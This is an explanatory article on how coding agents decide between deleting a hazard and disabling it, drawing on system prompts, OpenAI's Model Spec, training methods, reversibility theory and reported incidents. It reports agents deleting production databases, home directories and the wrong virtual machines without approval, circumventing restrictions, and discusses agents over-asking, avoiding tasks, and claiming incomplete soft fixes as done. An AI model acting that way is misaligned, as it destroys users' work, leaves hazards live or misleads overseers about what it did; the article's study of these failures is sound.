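# When "prefer reversible actions" leads AI agents to disable a hazard instead of removing it

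## Coding agents and the removal of hazards

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools, with little supervision. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program (the harness) scans that text for requests to open a file, replace some lines, run a command or use some other tool. The harness carries out each request on a real machine and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message to the user instead of requesting another tool. OpenAI's Codex and the agent inside Cursor, a code editor, both work this way. Such an agent can do most of what a programmer with the same permissions could do to a project, including deletion.

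Before the user's request, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product. The user usually never sees it. A system prompt can describe the tools, set the tone of replies, or list commands that the agent must not run without asking. Companies can rewrite it in an afternoon, which makes it a convenient place for rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on three models (Sol, the largest, then Terra and Luna), gives quick updating as one reason to keep the confirmation policy there. This policy sets out when an agent must stop and get a person's approval.

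A model specification is a public document that describes how a company's models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution. An agent editing code does not normally have this document in its context. The specification affects the agent mostly through safety training, in which the company has the model attempt large numbers of tasks, scores the attempts against its policies and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. If wiping a user's unsaved edits loses points in training, the model becomes less likely to wipe them later, even under a prompt with no rule on the subject, and the user has no way to read or delete that tendency.

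Developers can put the same caution in a model's prompt or in its training. OpenAI released earlier models with added prompting against overwriting users' data. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to avoid this so that they would not need "extra cautious prompting". Finding out why an agent hesitated over a deletion therefore means examining its training as well as its prompt, although only the prompt is a text that can be read.

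### Hazards and what an agent can do about them

Much of software maintenance is removing things, some of which are dangerous. A *hazard* is something in a system that can cause harm while it stays there, such as an unprotected endpoint or a leaked key. *Removal* is a fix after which nobody can run, read or use the hazard. In a *soft fix*, the agent stops short of removal and instead comments out, renames, disables, archives or routes around the hazard. A soft fix may or may not end the danger. If someone can still run, read or use the hazard after the fix, it is a *live hazard*.

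All four terms describe the state of the system, not the agent's motives. Removal also differs from deletion. If an agent deletes a leaked password from a file, anyone who already copied it can still use it, so the hazard remains until someone changes the password.

In an invented but ordinary case, a web application has an abandoned debug endpoint. An endpoint is an address at which the application answers requests, and a programmer once used this one to inspect the application's internal state from a browser. It has no login, so it returns recent customer records and configuration values to anyone who guesses the address. The code that builds the page is in its own file, the handler. One line in another file, the route, connects the address to the handler, and a configuration setting, the flag, switches the debugging tools on. The latest version of the handler file is committed in Git,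 the program that records successive versions of the project. The user asks the agent to close the security hole.

The agent has at least five options, none of which affects the public until someone deploys the changed code or configuration to the running server.

| What the agent does | What changes in the project | What a stranger gets at the address after deployment | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
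| Comments out the route | One line stops having any effect; the handler stays as it was | "Not found", unless another route leads to the same handler | Delete the comment mark |
| Renames the handler file | The file has a new name; its contents stay the same | It depends on how the application loads its handlers | Rename the file again |
| Turns off the flag | One configuration value | A refusal or "not found", wherever the new value applies | Turn the flag on |
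| Deletes the file and its route | Both disappear from the current version | "Not found" | Restore both from the last commit |
| Asks the user first | Nothing | The debug page, as before | Nothing to undo |

The effect of renaming is the hardest of these to predict. Some applications load each handler by its exact name, so renaming the file breaks the endpoint and may stop the whole application from starting. Others load every file in a certain folder, so a renamed file there keeps working, possibly at a new address. The flag may not take effect everywhere, because a test server or a second production server may have its own configuration that still has the old value.

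Deleting the handler is about as easy to undo here as commenting it out, even though it looks like the drastic option. Git holds the committed version, so one command restores it. If git had not tracked the file, the deletion could have been permanent. The old copy in git's history is harmless in this case because the hazard was a page that the live application served to strangers, and the application doesn't serve past versions of the file. A password in the file would still be a hazard, because it would remain readable in the history.

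There are still decent reasons to hold back from removing the page, since calling it "abandoned" is a judgement. The agent can search the project for code that calls the endpoint, but it can't see a monitoring script on someone else's machine that has fetched the page every night for three years. If such a script exists, the user will want to know before the page disappears. Asking the user first can bring this to light, but it leaves the page open until an answer comes, which might take a minute or a weekend. Asking can also be a way of avoiding the job. For one of its monitoring tests, OpenAI built a setting in which an agent seeks permission although the task is already clear and no policy requires confirmation, and classed the behaviour as task avoidance.

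### Why developers ask for caution

Developers who tell agents to be careful with deletion are guarding against something that happens.

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to run their operations. On 24 or 25 April 2026 (accounts differ), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing what Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes as a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. When the agent hit a problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*. That volume held the production database, which contained customers' real data. A single call deleted the volume and its backups in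 nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

Crane mostly blamed the infrastructure rather than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he pointed to Railway's interface, which let one call destroy a volume without confirmation, and to the storage of backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access tokens also had permissions broad enough to let it reach production from the test system. More hesitation in the agent might have prevented the loss that day, but it would not have repaired any of these faults. The agent deleted the volume while trying to fix a fault, and it chose the wrong thing to remove.

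The next well-known losses came in July 2026, days after OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6. Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's own documents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given Codex a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode, and a review subagent ran a command that deletes a directory and everything in it. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, wrote that the same model had deleted his entire production database, according to Slashdot. By 15 July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) had reported three developers' separate accounts of lost data.

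These were the developers' own accounts, but OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports and accepted that the model had deleted files unexpectedly. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to the machine and were running it without a sandbox (a restriction that confines the agent to certain folders) or automatic review of its actions. The model would try to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, then mistakenly delete `$HOME` itself. A command that uses a variable acts on its current value, so a cleanup meant for temporary files could delete the user's documents.

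According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said such deletions are extremely rare and should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand briefing, reports that OpenAI changed Codex in August so that a deletion command checks its target before it runs.

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour internally before the public complaints. In one episode in the card, a user authorised Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. The user had approved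 deletion, but Sol applied that approval to the wrong machines.

#### How often it happens

OpenAI used a simulation to estimate how often the models misbehaved. It took the openings of coding sessions that its staff had run with GPT-5.5 and a near-final version of Sol, and had each model continue from the same points while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor classified the final turn of each continuation by type of misbehaviour and by severity, from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found that Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, but described the absolute rates as low.

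The card shows the rates in a chart but gives no percentages in its text, and the figures in circulation come from commentators. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* puts destructive behaviour at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, or about 19 and 3 cases in 100,000, a sixfold rise. Those second-hand figures deserve some caution until OpenAI publishes them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, gives 0.25% for a different kind of level-3 behaviour, circumventing restrictions. If both commentators are right, Sol circumvented restrictions about thirteen times as often as it acted destructively.

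The percentage can't serve as a risk per action, because the monitor classified the final turn of a simulated session, and one turn can contain many actions or none. It therefore doesn't support Vaughan's claim that a heavy user, whose agent takes thousands of actions a day, should expect a destructive event within a working week. OpenAI also warns that its internal traffic differs from outside use. Its staff often run the models at the highest reasoning efforts, and OpenAI suspects that the persistence Sol shows at those settings is part of the cause.

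A second test in the card is closer to everyday editing. OpenAI added simulated user changes to a project, gave the model a difficult task in the same project, and checked whether those changes survived. The first row below gives the score for preserving the changes, and the second gives the score for preserving them and also completing the task correctly.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
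|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor at sparing the user's work. The table doesn't show whether the move from prompting to training caused this, because it has no results for Sol with the old prompting restored. If the scores are shares of attempts, the gap between the two rows means that in about two attempts out of five Sol left the user's data alone but did not do the job. Hard tasks probably account for much of that gap, but an agent can still get a perfect score for destroying nothing without doing what the user asked.

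OpenAI's cautious prompting predates the July deletions, but it was meant to prevent that kind of loss. In each of these cases, the user wanted to keep what was deleted, and a few seconds' hesitation would have saved a database or a home directory. By contrast, the user wants the debug endpoint gone, git can restore the file, and a stranger may find the page for as long as it stays up. An agent that has learned from its prompt or training to treat deletion as dangerous brings the same habit to this task, where deletion is the fix.

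## What prompts, specifications and training say about deletion

The system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers this kind of caution under the heading "Executing actions with care". Outsiders know the wording from the program's code. *Executing Actions with Care*, a third-party web page, reproduces the passage in full, and CodeDocs Vault, a separate set of notes on the code, locates it in the same source file as that page does.

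### Claude Code's prompt

In the passage, Anthropic asks the agent to consider an action's reversibility and its "blast radius", meaning how much it could affect beyond its target. The agent can generally "freely take local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests", but it should check with the user before an action that is hard to reverse, affects systems beyond the user's own environment or is otherwise risky. Anthropic's reason is that pausing to confirm takes little time, whereas an unwanted action can lose work or send an unintended message.

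Anthropic then lists examples of actions to confirm, including deleting files, dropping database tables, killing processes, removing or downgrading packages, and changing shared permissions. Many of these are ordinary ways to remove a hazard. If attackers have slipped malicious code into the latest release of a package, the fix is to remove the package or go back to an earlier release, and under this guidance the agent should ask before doing either.

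Here is how the passage applies to the debug endpoint from the previous section, assuming that Git holds the latest version of every file.

| What the agent does | What the passage asks of it |
|---|---|
| Comments out the route | Go ahead: this is an edit |
| Deletes the route's line | Go ahead: this is also an edit |
| Turns off the flag | Go ahead in a local file; ask first if the setting is on a shared server |
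| Renames the handler file | Probably go ahead: renaming is local, easy to reverse and absent from the examples |
| Deletes the handler file | Ask first: "deleting files" is among the examples |

Deleting the handler file therefore requires one more question to the user than commenting out the route. An agent that is trying to finish without interrupting anybody has a reason to comment out the route instead, but researchers have barely tested whether agents act on this incentive.

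When deletion is the right fix, though, Anthropic tells the agent to inform the user about the deletion and ask for confirmation. The passage does not suggest disabling something as a substitute for deleting it. An agent that quietly comments out the route to avoid asking about the file is skipping the confirmation that Anthropic told it to seek.

The stricter treatment of deletion also applies only to whole files. An agent can cut forty lines from a file with the same editing tool it would use to comment them out, and both count as editing. The rule about deleting files therefore doesn't justify commenting out a dangerous function instead of removing it.

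The general principle and the examples do not quite agree. Deleting the committed handler file is a local, reversible action, so the agent may go ahead under the principle. But it must ask first under the examples, because Anthropic lists "deleting files" without an exception for files that Git can restore. An edit can permanently destroy work if it overwrites uncommitted changes, which Anthropic does list as destructive. An agent could reasonably read the passage either way for the handler. The cautious reading means asking before removing the hazard, rather than removing it at once.

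Anthropic also tells the agent not to use a destructive action on an obstacle "to simply make it go away". If the agent finds a lock file (a marker that a program leaves to keep others from using a resource), it should find out which process holds the lock instead of deleting the file. Unfamiliar files may be the user's work in progress. This is sensible advice about obstacles, and PocketOS might still have had its database if the agent involved had followed something like it. The case is different when the user wants a hazard gone, because removing it is then the task. In the same paragraph, Anthropic tells the agent to look for root causes and fix the underlying problem rather than bypass safety checks. That advice gives little support for leaving an unprotected page in the project with its route commented out.

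#### When the user has already agreed

Anthropic lets the agent skip the default confirmation if the user explicitly asks it to work more autonomously, but the agent must still attend to the risks. Users can also authorise actions in advance in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Authorization "stands for the scope specified, not beyond", so a single approval does not carry over to other situations.

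Whether an agent should ask before deleting therefore depends on how the request is worded. A user who types "delete the debug endpoint and its file" has named the action and its target, so asking for confirmation would add little. "Close the security hole" doesn't specify a method, so an agent that asks before deleting the file is following the passage as written. Requests like the second are probably more common, because a user who knows exactly which file to delete can do it without an agent.

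The incentive gets stronger when nobody is there to answer. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a paragraph that Claude Code produced when asked why it kept starting work its user had not approved. The agent said the paragraph came from its system prompt, but a model can misreport its own prompt, so this is weaker evidence than a copy taken from the code. The paragraph tells the agent that the user is not watching and that a question will block the work. It instructs the agent to carry on with reversible actions that follow from the request and to stop "only for destructive actions or genuine scope changes the user must decide."

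Suppose the agent, working under those instructions, finds the debug page at two in the morning. If it treats deleting the handler as destructive, it stops, and the page stays up until the user wakes. If it comments out the route instead, it can finish the job. Commenting out is the better choice for the user that night, provided that the change reaches the running server and the agent reports that the handler is still there. It then serves as *containment*, a temporary measure that blocks the harm until the handler is removed. But the quoted paragraph includes no instruction to come back and finish the removal, so the agent could leave the route commented out for months.

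#### Rules that favour deletion

Anthropic's prompt also discourages some leftovers in code. A few lines before the care passage, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, another copy of the prompt, includes a rule against renaming unused variables or leaving comments to mark where code was removed. It continues: "If you are certain that something is unused, you can delete it completely."

This rule helps somewhat with dead code and less with hazards. The agent can't be certain that the debug endpoint is unused, because a monitoring script might call it. The rule does not apply at all to a hazard in daily use, such as a login page with a flaw. Even for unused code, the rule permits deletion ("you can") rather than requiring it, and Anthropic still wants the agent to get confirmation before deleting a file. An agent following both rules would ask before deleting an unused file but not before deleting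 an unused function.

Both rules appear to have lasted until at least version 2.1.186 of 22 June 2026. For that version, *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection that the software company Piebald extracts from each release by script, lists the care passage, a shorter version of it, and a separate instruction that Piebald summarises as "Delete unused code completely rather than adding compatibility shims" (small pieces of code that keep an old interface working). The care passage is 590 tokens (word fragments) long, and the instruction on unused code is 52. Claude Code assembles its prompt from more than 500 such pieces depending on the settings, so an agent in a given session may not receive all three.

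Piebald also lists prompts for a security monitor, which uses the model a second time to check an autonomous agent's actions against rules for what to block and allow. One of them covers edits that remove text. When the monitor is running, an agent that deletes lines from a file may therefore face more scrutiny than the words "freely take" suggest.

Anthropic's older rules on Git have a clearer exception for deletion that the user wants. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) documents a "Git Safety Protocol" that Anthropic added to the prompt in September 2025, with version 2.0 of Claude Code. It forbids the agent to run destructive or irreversible Git commands "unless explicitly requested". The page suggests that the new rules respond to real incidents, which is likely but unconfirmed. The exception works only if the user knows enough to request the particular command, and a user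 who asks the agent to "close the security hole" may not.

Another Anthropic rule limits the harm a soft fix can do. In the code that CodeDocs Vault reproduces, the agent must "never characterize incomplete or broken work as done". A programmer's comment beside the rule justifies it by citing a false-claims rate of 29–30% for a model labelled Capybara v8, against 16.7% for v4. An agent that comments out the route and reports that it has removed the endpoint would break this rule. If it reports that it has disabled the route and left the handler in place, the user can decide what to do next. The rule also forbids calling finished work "partial", so an agent that wrongly believes the page is unreachable would report success without hedging.

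### Specifications

Anthropic wrote Claude Code's prompt for one product, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers every kind of agent. The Spec's October edition has a section headed "Control and communicate side effects". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the section to 12 September 2025, when OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. The notes list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to this section.

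OpenAI asks its models to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones" and gives deleting files on a user's computer as an example of a side effect. It also asks them to keep each action in proportion to its objective and to favour approaches that cause little disruption and, when possible, are easy to reverse. Models should prefer changes they can reverse themselves over changes the user would have to reverse.

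When the assistant plans something irreversible, OpenAI suggests that it back up the current state, try the operation in a dry run that changes nothing, or document how to reverse what it did. The first precaution is *prior-state capture*, which means saving the state before an action, by commit, snapshot or backup, so that it can be restored. An agent can therefore commit the debug handler to Git and then delete it, which satisfies the preference for reversibility as well as commenting it out would. Claude Code's care passage has no equivalent suggestion, and its main remedy is to ask the user.

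There is a good argument that the section should not discourage removal at all. A side effect is something that happens besides what the user wanted. If the user wants the debug page gone, removing it is the objective, and a side effect would be something like breaking a colleague's monitoring script. OpenAI's wording fits this reading because the section applies "within the defined scope of autonomy", meaning the limits the user and the assistant have agreed on for the task.

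OpenAI's own example, by contrast, favors archiving over deleting. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the response OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant warns that both could be hard to undo. It proposes to show the user a list before unsubscribing and to "archive promotional emails instead of deleting them". In the response marked as a violation, the assistant starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk, without showing the user what will be affected or checking borderline cases.

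This example comes closer than anything else in these documents to recommending a soft fix. The user explicitly asked for deletion, and OpenAI's model answer offers to archive instead. But the assistant makes the offer openly and asks whether the user would like it done differently, so the user can still insist on deletion. Old promotional emails are also harmless, so the user loses only some tidiness if the assistant archives too many. If an archived email contains a leaked password, however, anyone with access to the archive can still read it, and OpenAI gives no companion example in which keeping a copy causes the harm. A model trained on the email case could learn to offer archiving when someone asks for deletion without learning when that offer is a bad one.

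#### What happens when the agreed scope is too narrow

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that can't complete a task within the agreed scope, or could get a much better result with a broader one, should notify the user and seek approval. This is the Spec's most direct rule against a silent soft fix. An agent that believes it may edit but not delete should therefore explain that the removal requires a deletion. It would break the rule if it commented out the route and called the job finished.

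OpenAI places both sections at "root" level, the highest in its order of authority, so users and developers cannot override them. They can still widen the scope without overriding either section. For example, telling an agent at the start that it may delete any file under version control changes what it needs to ask about.

OpenAI also writes that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that repeated requests over trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Asking too often is therefore a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. A *confirmation gate*, which is a rule or mechanism that stops an agent until a person approves the action, works only if the person reads the request. Someone who has just approved thirty harmless file deletions may not look closely at the next one. On this reasoning, asking about a handler file that Git can restore makes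 a later request, perhaps about a production database, slightly less effective.

#### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, gives a broader warning about excess caution. It says the risks of Claude being unhelpful or overly cautious are "just as real" to Anthropic as the risks of its being harmful or dishonest, and that failing to help usually has a downside even when it is justified. The passage is about helpfulness in general, so applying it to deletion requires a short inference. When an agent leaves the debug page up because deletion seemed risky, one downside is that strangers can read customer records.

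They also discuss when to give a model firm rules and when to rely on its judgement. Rules are easier to predict and check, and they make most sense where mistakes are severe, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. Wiping a production database is severe enough to justify a rule, but a rigid rule against deletion no longer serves its purpose when it protects an old handler file that is under version control.

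Anthropic's current understanding is that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow this rule even where it did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as an entity "that cares more about covering myself" than about the user's needs. A rule against ever deleting anything without permission could plausibly have a similar effect. The model might learn to protect itself from blame for a deletion, which it could do rather well by disabling a hazard instead of removing it. The example from Askell and colleagues is not about code, and they give no measurements with it.

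OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training, and the Spec itself acknowledges that production models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The passages above are therefore evidence of what the companies want, but they do not show how far a model has absorbed them.

### Training against destructive actions

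OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one way to make a model act on such a preference. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. For example, an agent might return to a file, find text it did not write, mistake the difference for a fault and restore its own version, deleting the user's work.

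To train this out of the model, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored, as in safety training. A simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's ongoing work, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added text to the prompt of the Codex CLI, the version that runs in a terminal, so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. It then built a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions.

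OpenAI's addition to the Codex prompt is much narrower than Anthropic's passage for Claude Code, which covers whole categories of action, from deleting files to sending messages. The addition applies only when the user and the agent have changed the same thing. It would give an agent removing the debug endpoint no reason to hesitate unless the user was also editing the handler.

The reward is similarly narrow. As described, it does not penalise deleting a file at the user's request, because that does not revert the user's edits. The worry is that the model might learn to avoid deletion in general. An agent can protect all of the user's changes that way or by reading them and working around them, and the reward as described is the same in both cases.

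A reward for completing the task would not necessarily distinguish disabling a hazard from removing it. In a hypothetical training task, the agent must close the debug endpoint, and an automatic test then requests the page. If the agent comments out the route, the test gets "not found" and passes. The agent earns the rewards for finishing the task and for preserving the user's edits, as it would if it deleted the handler. Only a test for the leftover handler could detect the difference. OpenAI does not describe in that part of the card how it combined the reward for preserving edits with rewards for other behaviour.

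OpenAI gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can hide dangerous operations. In both, the user asks the agent to remove something, and the danger is *over-deletion*, or removing more than the task required. A good test of "clean the folder" would check both that the right files were deleted and that the others survived. In its account of the training and evaluation, OpenAI describes only the second kind of check and reports no test that the agent could fail by keeping a file it should have deleted.

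The later test for GPT-5.6, described in the previous section, comes closer because it also scores whether the agent completed the task correctly. But the scores do not separate tasks that required deletion from those that did not. A model that never deleted anything could score well on preserving the user's changes, and how far its completion score fell would depend on how many tasks required deletion.

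### Limits outside the model

A company can also restrict what a model is able to do, beyond shaping what it tends to do through prompts and training. Codex on a user's own computer runs by default in a sandbox that confines its file edits to the current project and disables network access, although users can approve commands that run outside it. The sandbox restricts edits by location, so the agent can delete the debug handler inside the project as easily as it can comment out the route, but it can't touch the user's photographs outside the project without approval.

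*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) instead proposes a limit that depends on reversibility. The system is for a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's network for intruders, and is not a coding agent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning investigates and reaches a verdict. The language models do not choose the response. One explains the result to the analyst, and another, the Critic, checks that there is enough evidence for the proposed action.

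The system sorts its countermeasures into two groups. Isolating an email or ending a live session counts as reversible. Wiping data or destroying a credential, such as a password or access key, counts as irreversible. When the system acts alone, it can use only the reversible measures, and a person must approve anything irreversible. The system must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes, so that an analyst can undo the action with one click. (It's hard to see what the script for wiped data would contain, unless someone had taken a backup first.)

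The system's error rate is a good reason for this limit. On recorded attacks from a real network, its precision was 0.91, so about one in eleven of the events it flagged was a false alarm. If it ends an innocent employee's session, the employee can log in again, but wiping the employee's laptop may do permanent damage.

In their threat model, Vallabhaneni and colleagues assume an intruder who is already inside the network and spreads by using stolen credentials. The system can end the intruder's session by itself, but this containment may not last long, because an intruder who still has a working password can open another session. Destroying the credential would prevent that, but the system must wait before doing so.

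The length of the wait is unclear. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval. Their breakdown covers the alert, the analysis and the time the language model takes to write its explanation, but no time for a person to read the explanation and decide. So 6.3 seconds is the time it takes to put the question to the analyst, and the answer may take longer, especially at night.

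The paper is also inconsistent about which actions need human approval. Its description of the architecture says the system cannot change any infrastructure until a person clicks to approve. Its later description of permission levels says reversible containment runs automatically once the Critic has checked it. If every change needs approval, a soft fix has to wait just as removal does, so it has no advantage. If only irreversible changes need approval, the system can always apply the soft fix immediately. The evaluation covers data loading, alert speed, detection and response time, but it does not test the approval gate, so it does not resolve the inconsistency.

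### The instructions compared

The table lists the main instructions and, for comparison, the training reward. The last column shows what each implies when the user's task is to remove something.

| Source | Exact words | What the agent may do | When removal is the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's care passage, in *Executing Actions with Care* | "Generally you can freely take local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests" | Edit files, which includes commenting out or cutting lines | Ask before deleting a file; no mention of soft fixes |
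| Claude Code's rule on unused code, in *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* | "If you are certain that something is unused, you can delete it completely" | Delete code that it knows to be unused | Delete unused code; no guidance on a hazard still in use |
| Claude Code's Git rules, in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* | "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands unless explicitly requested" | Run Git commands that destroy nothing, subject to the other Git rules | Run the destructive command if the user explicitly asked for it |
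| Claude Code's paragraph on autonomous work, quoted by Milco | "Stop only for destructive actions or genuine scope changes the user must decide" | Carry on with reversible actions that follow from the request | Stop and wait if the removal counts as destructive |
| Model Spec, by OpenAI | "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones" | Act within the agreed scope, with precautions before irreversible steps | In the email example, offer to archive instead and let the user decide |
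| Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues | "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe | Weigh the cost of not helping against the risk of harm | By inference, count the harm from a hazard left in place |
| Codex training, by OpenAI | "positive reinforcement if it did not revert the user's changes" | Anything that leaves the user's edits in place | No reward or test described for a correct deletion |
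| SENTINEL-RL, by Vallabhaneni and colleagues | "locked into executing only reversible tactics" | Contain a threat, for example by ending a session | Wait for a person to approve wiping data or destroying a credential |

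## What makes an action reversible

Most of these instructions depend on telling reversible actions from irreversible ones. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, define an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it.

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, state this for STRIPS, a simple planning language. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a set of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). Taking the action in state *s* produces a new state:

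*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words, start with *s*, take out the facts in del(*a*) and put in the facts in add(*a*). Now let *S* be a set of possible starting states. The action is *uniformly S-reversible* if there is a single sequence of actions π, the reverse plan, that works for every *s* in *S* where the action is possible:

π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on which states *S* includes. One of their examples has a single fact, *f*, and two actions. The action del-*f* makes *f* false and requires it to be true beforehand, while add-*f* makes *f* true and requires nothing. Suppose *f* means "the debug flag is on". Turning the flag off is reversible because it must have been on before, so turning it on again restores the earlier state. Turning the flag on is harder to reverse because it may have been on already. The result is the same either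 way, so no single plan restores both possible starting states. Whoever wants to undo the action has to know what the setting was.

Overwriting a file raises the same problem on a larger scale. The new version could have replaced any number of different old versions, so restoring the old one requires a record of it.

The definition also covers only the facts that someone chose to include in the model. If an agent turns the debug page on and then off, the flag returns to its original value. A stranger who read customer records in between still has them, but a model that includes only the flag doesn't represent the exposure.

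### Conditions for an agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, adapt the idea to AI agents that call tools. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

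An action that meets all of these is a *reversible action*: whoever took it can restore the prior state, and no outside effect remains.

To reverse an action, an agent needs a record of the earlier state that was made before the action and survives it. PocketOS's backups did not survive. The agent also needs to be able to restore the earlier state from that record. An audit log may contain every earlier value of a setting, but the agent may need an administrator to restore any of them.

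The condition about outsiders is the hardest to apply, because almost any change might send somebody a notification. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. If a notification is a by-product, they judge only the underlying change. They acknowledge that a stricter reader, who counts every possible observation, would rate many actions as harder to undo.

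### Restoration and compensation

People use "undo" to mean either restoring the earlier state or making up for a change they can't take back. Database researchers call the second *compensation*. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long-running job into smaller transactions. If the job fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

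*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, by Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, uses the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop can refund the price or offer store credit. But by then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier for more stock, and the shop may have added the customer to its mailing list. Whether to cancel the order or remove the customer from the list is a matter of policy. The shop's records end up consistent, but they may differ from what they would have been without the sale.

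Waghmare and Sufi found a smaller leftover in SQLite, a widely used database program. Creating a table with automatically numbered rows also creates an internal table that keeps count. When they dropped the new table, the internal one remained, but empty. Few users would mind, but dropping the table compensated for creating it without restoring the database to its original state.

Their five classes build on this distinction. The examples below are tools they tested, each with its class from their draft ratings.

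| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Viewing staged changes in Git | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable state | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
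| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Clearing Git's staging area | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Running a query that changes a database | Never act alone |

An action gets the class of its worst effect, and a tool the system does not recognise gets R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

R3 also covers all changes to access, credentials and availability. The agent must therefore ask the user before replacing a leaked password, however urgent the replacement is. It arguably must also ask before taking a live page offline, but this gives it no reason to comment out the debug endpoint's route instead of removing it, since both changes take the page offline.

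### How firm the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. They rated 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and they describe what the tools can do rather than how often agents take irreversible actions.

MCP lets a server's author label a tool as read-only, destructive (as opposed to additive), safe to call repeatedly, or able to reach outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Applications are supposed to assume the worst about a tool without labels and to distrust labels from an unknown server, which could label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

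None of the labels covers whether anyone can undo the action. "Destructive" is a poor substitute, because an agent can restore a committed file after deleting it but can't recall a sent email, yet the deletion counts as destructive and the email as additive. According to the blog, applications mostly use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, so an agent may have to ask about a deletion it could reverse with Git.

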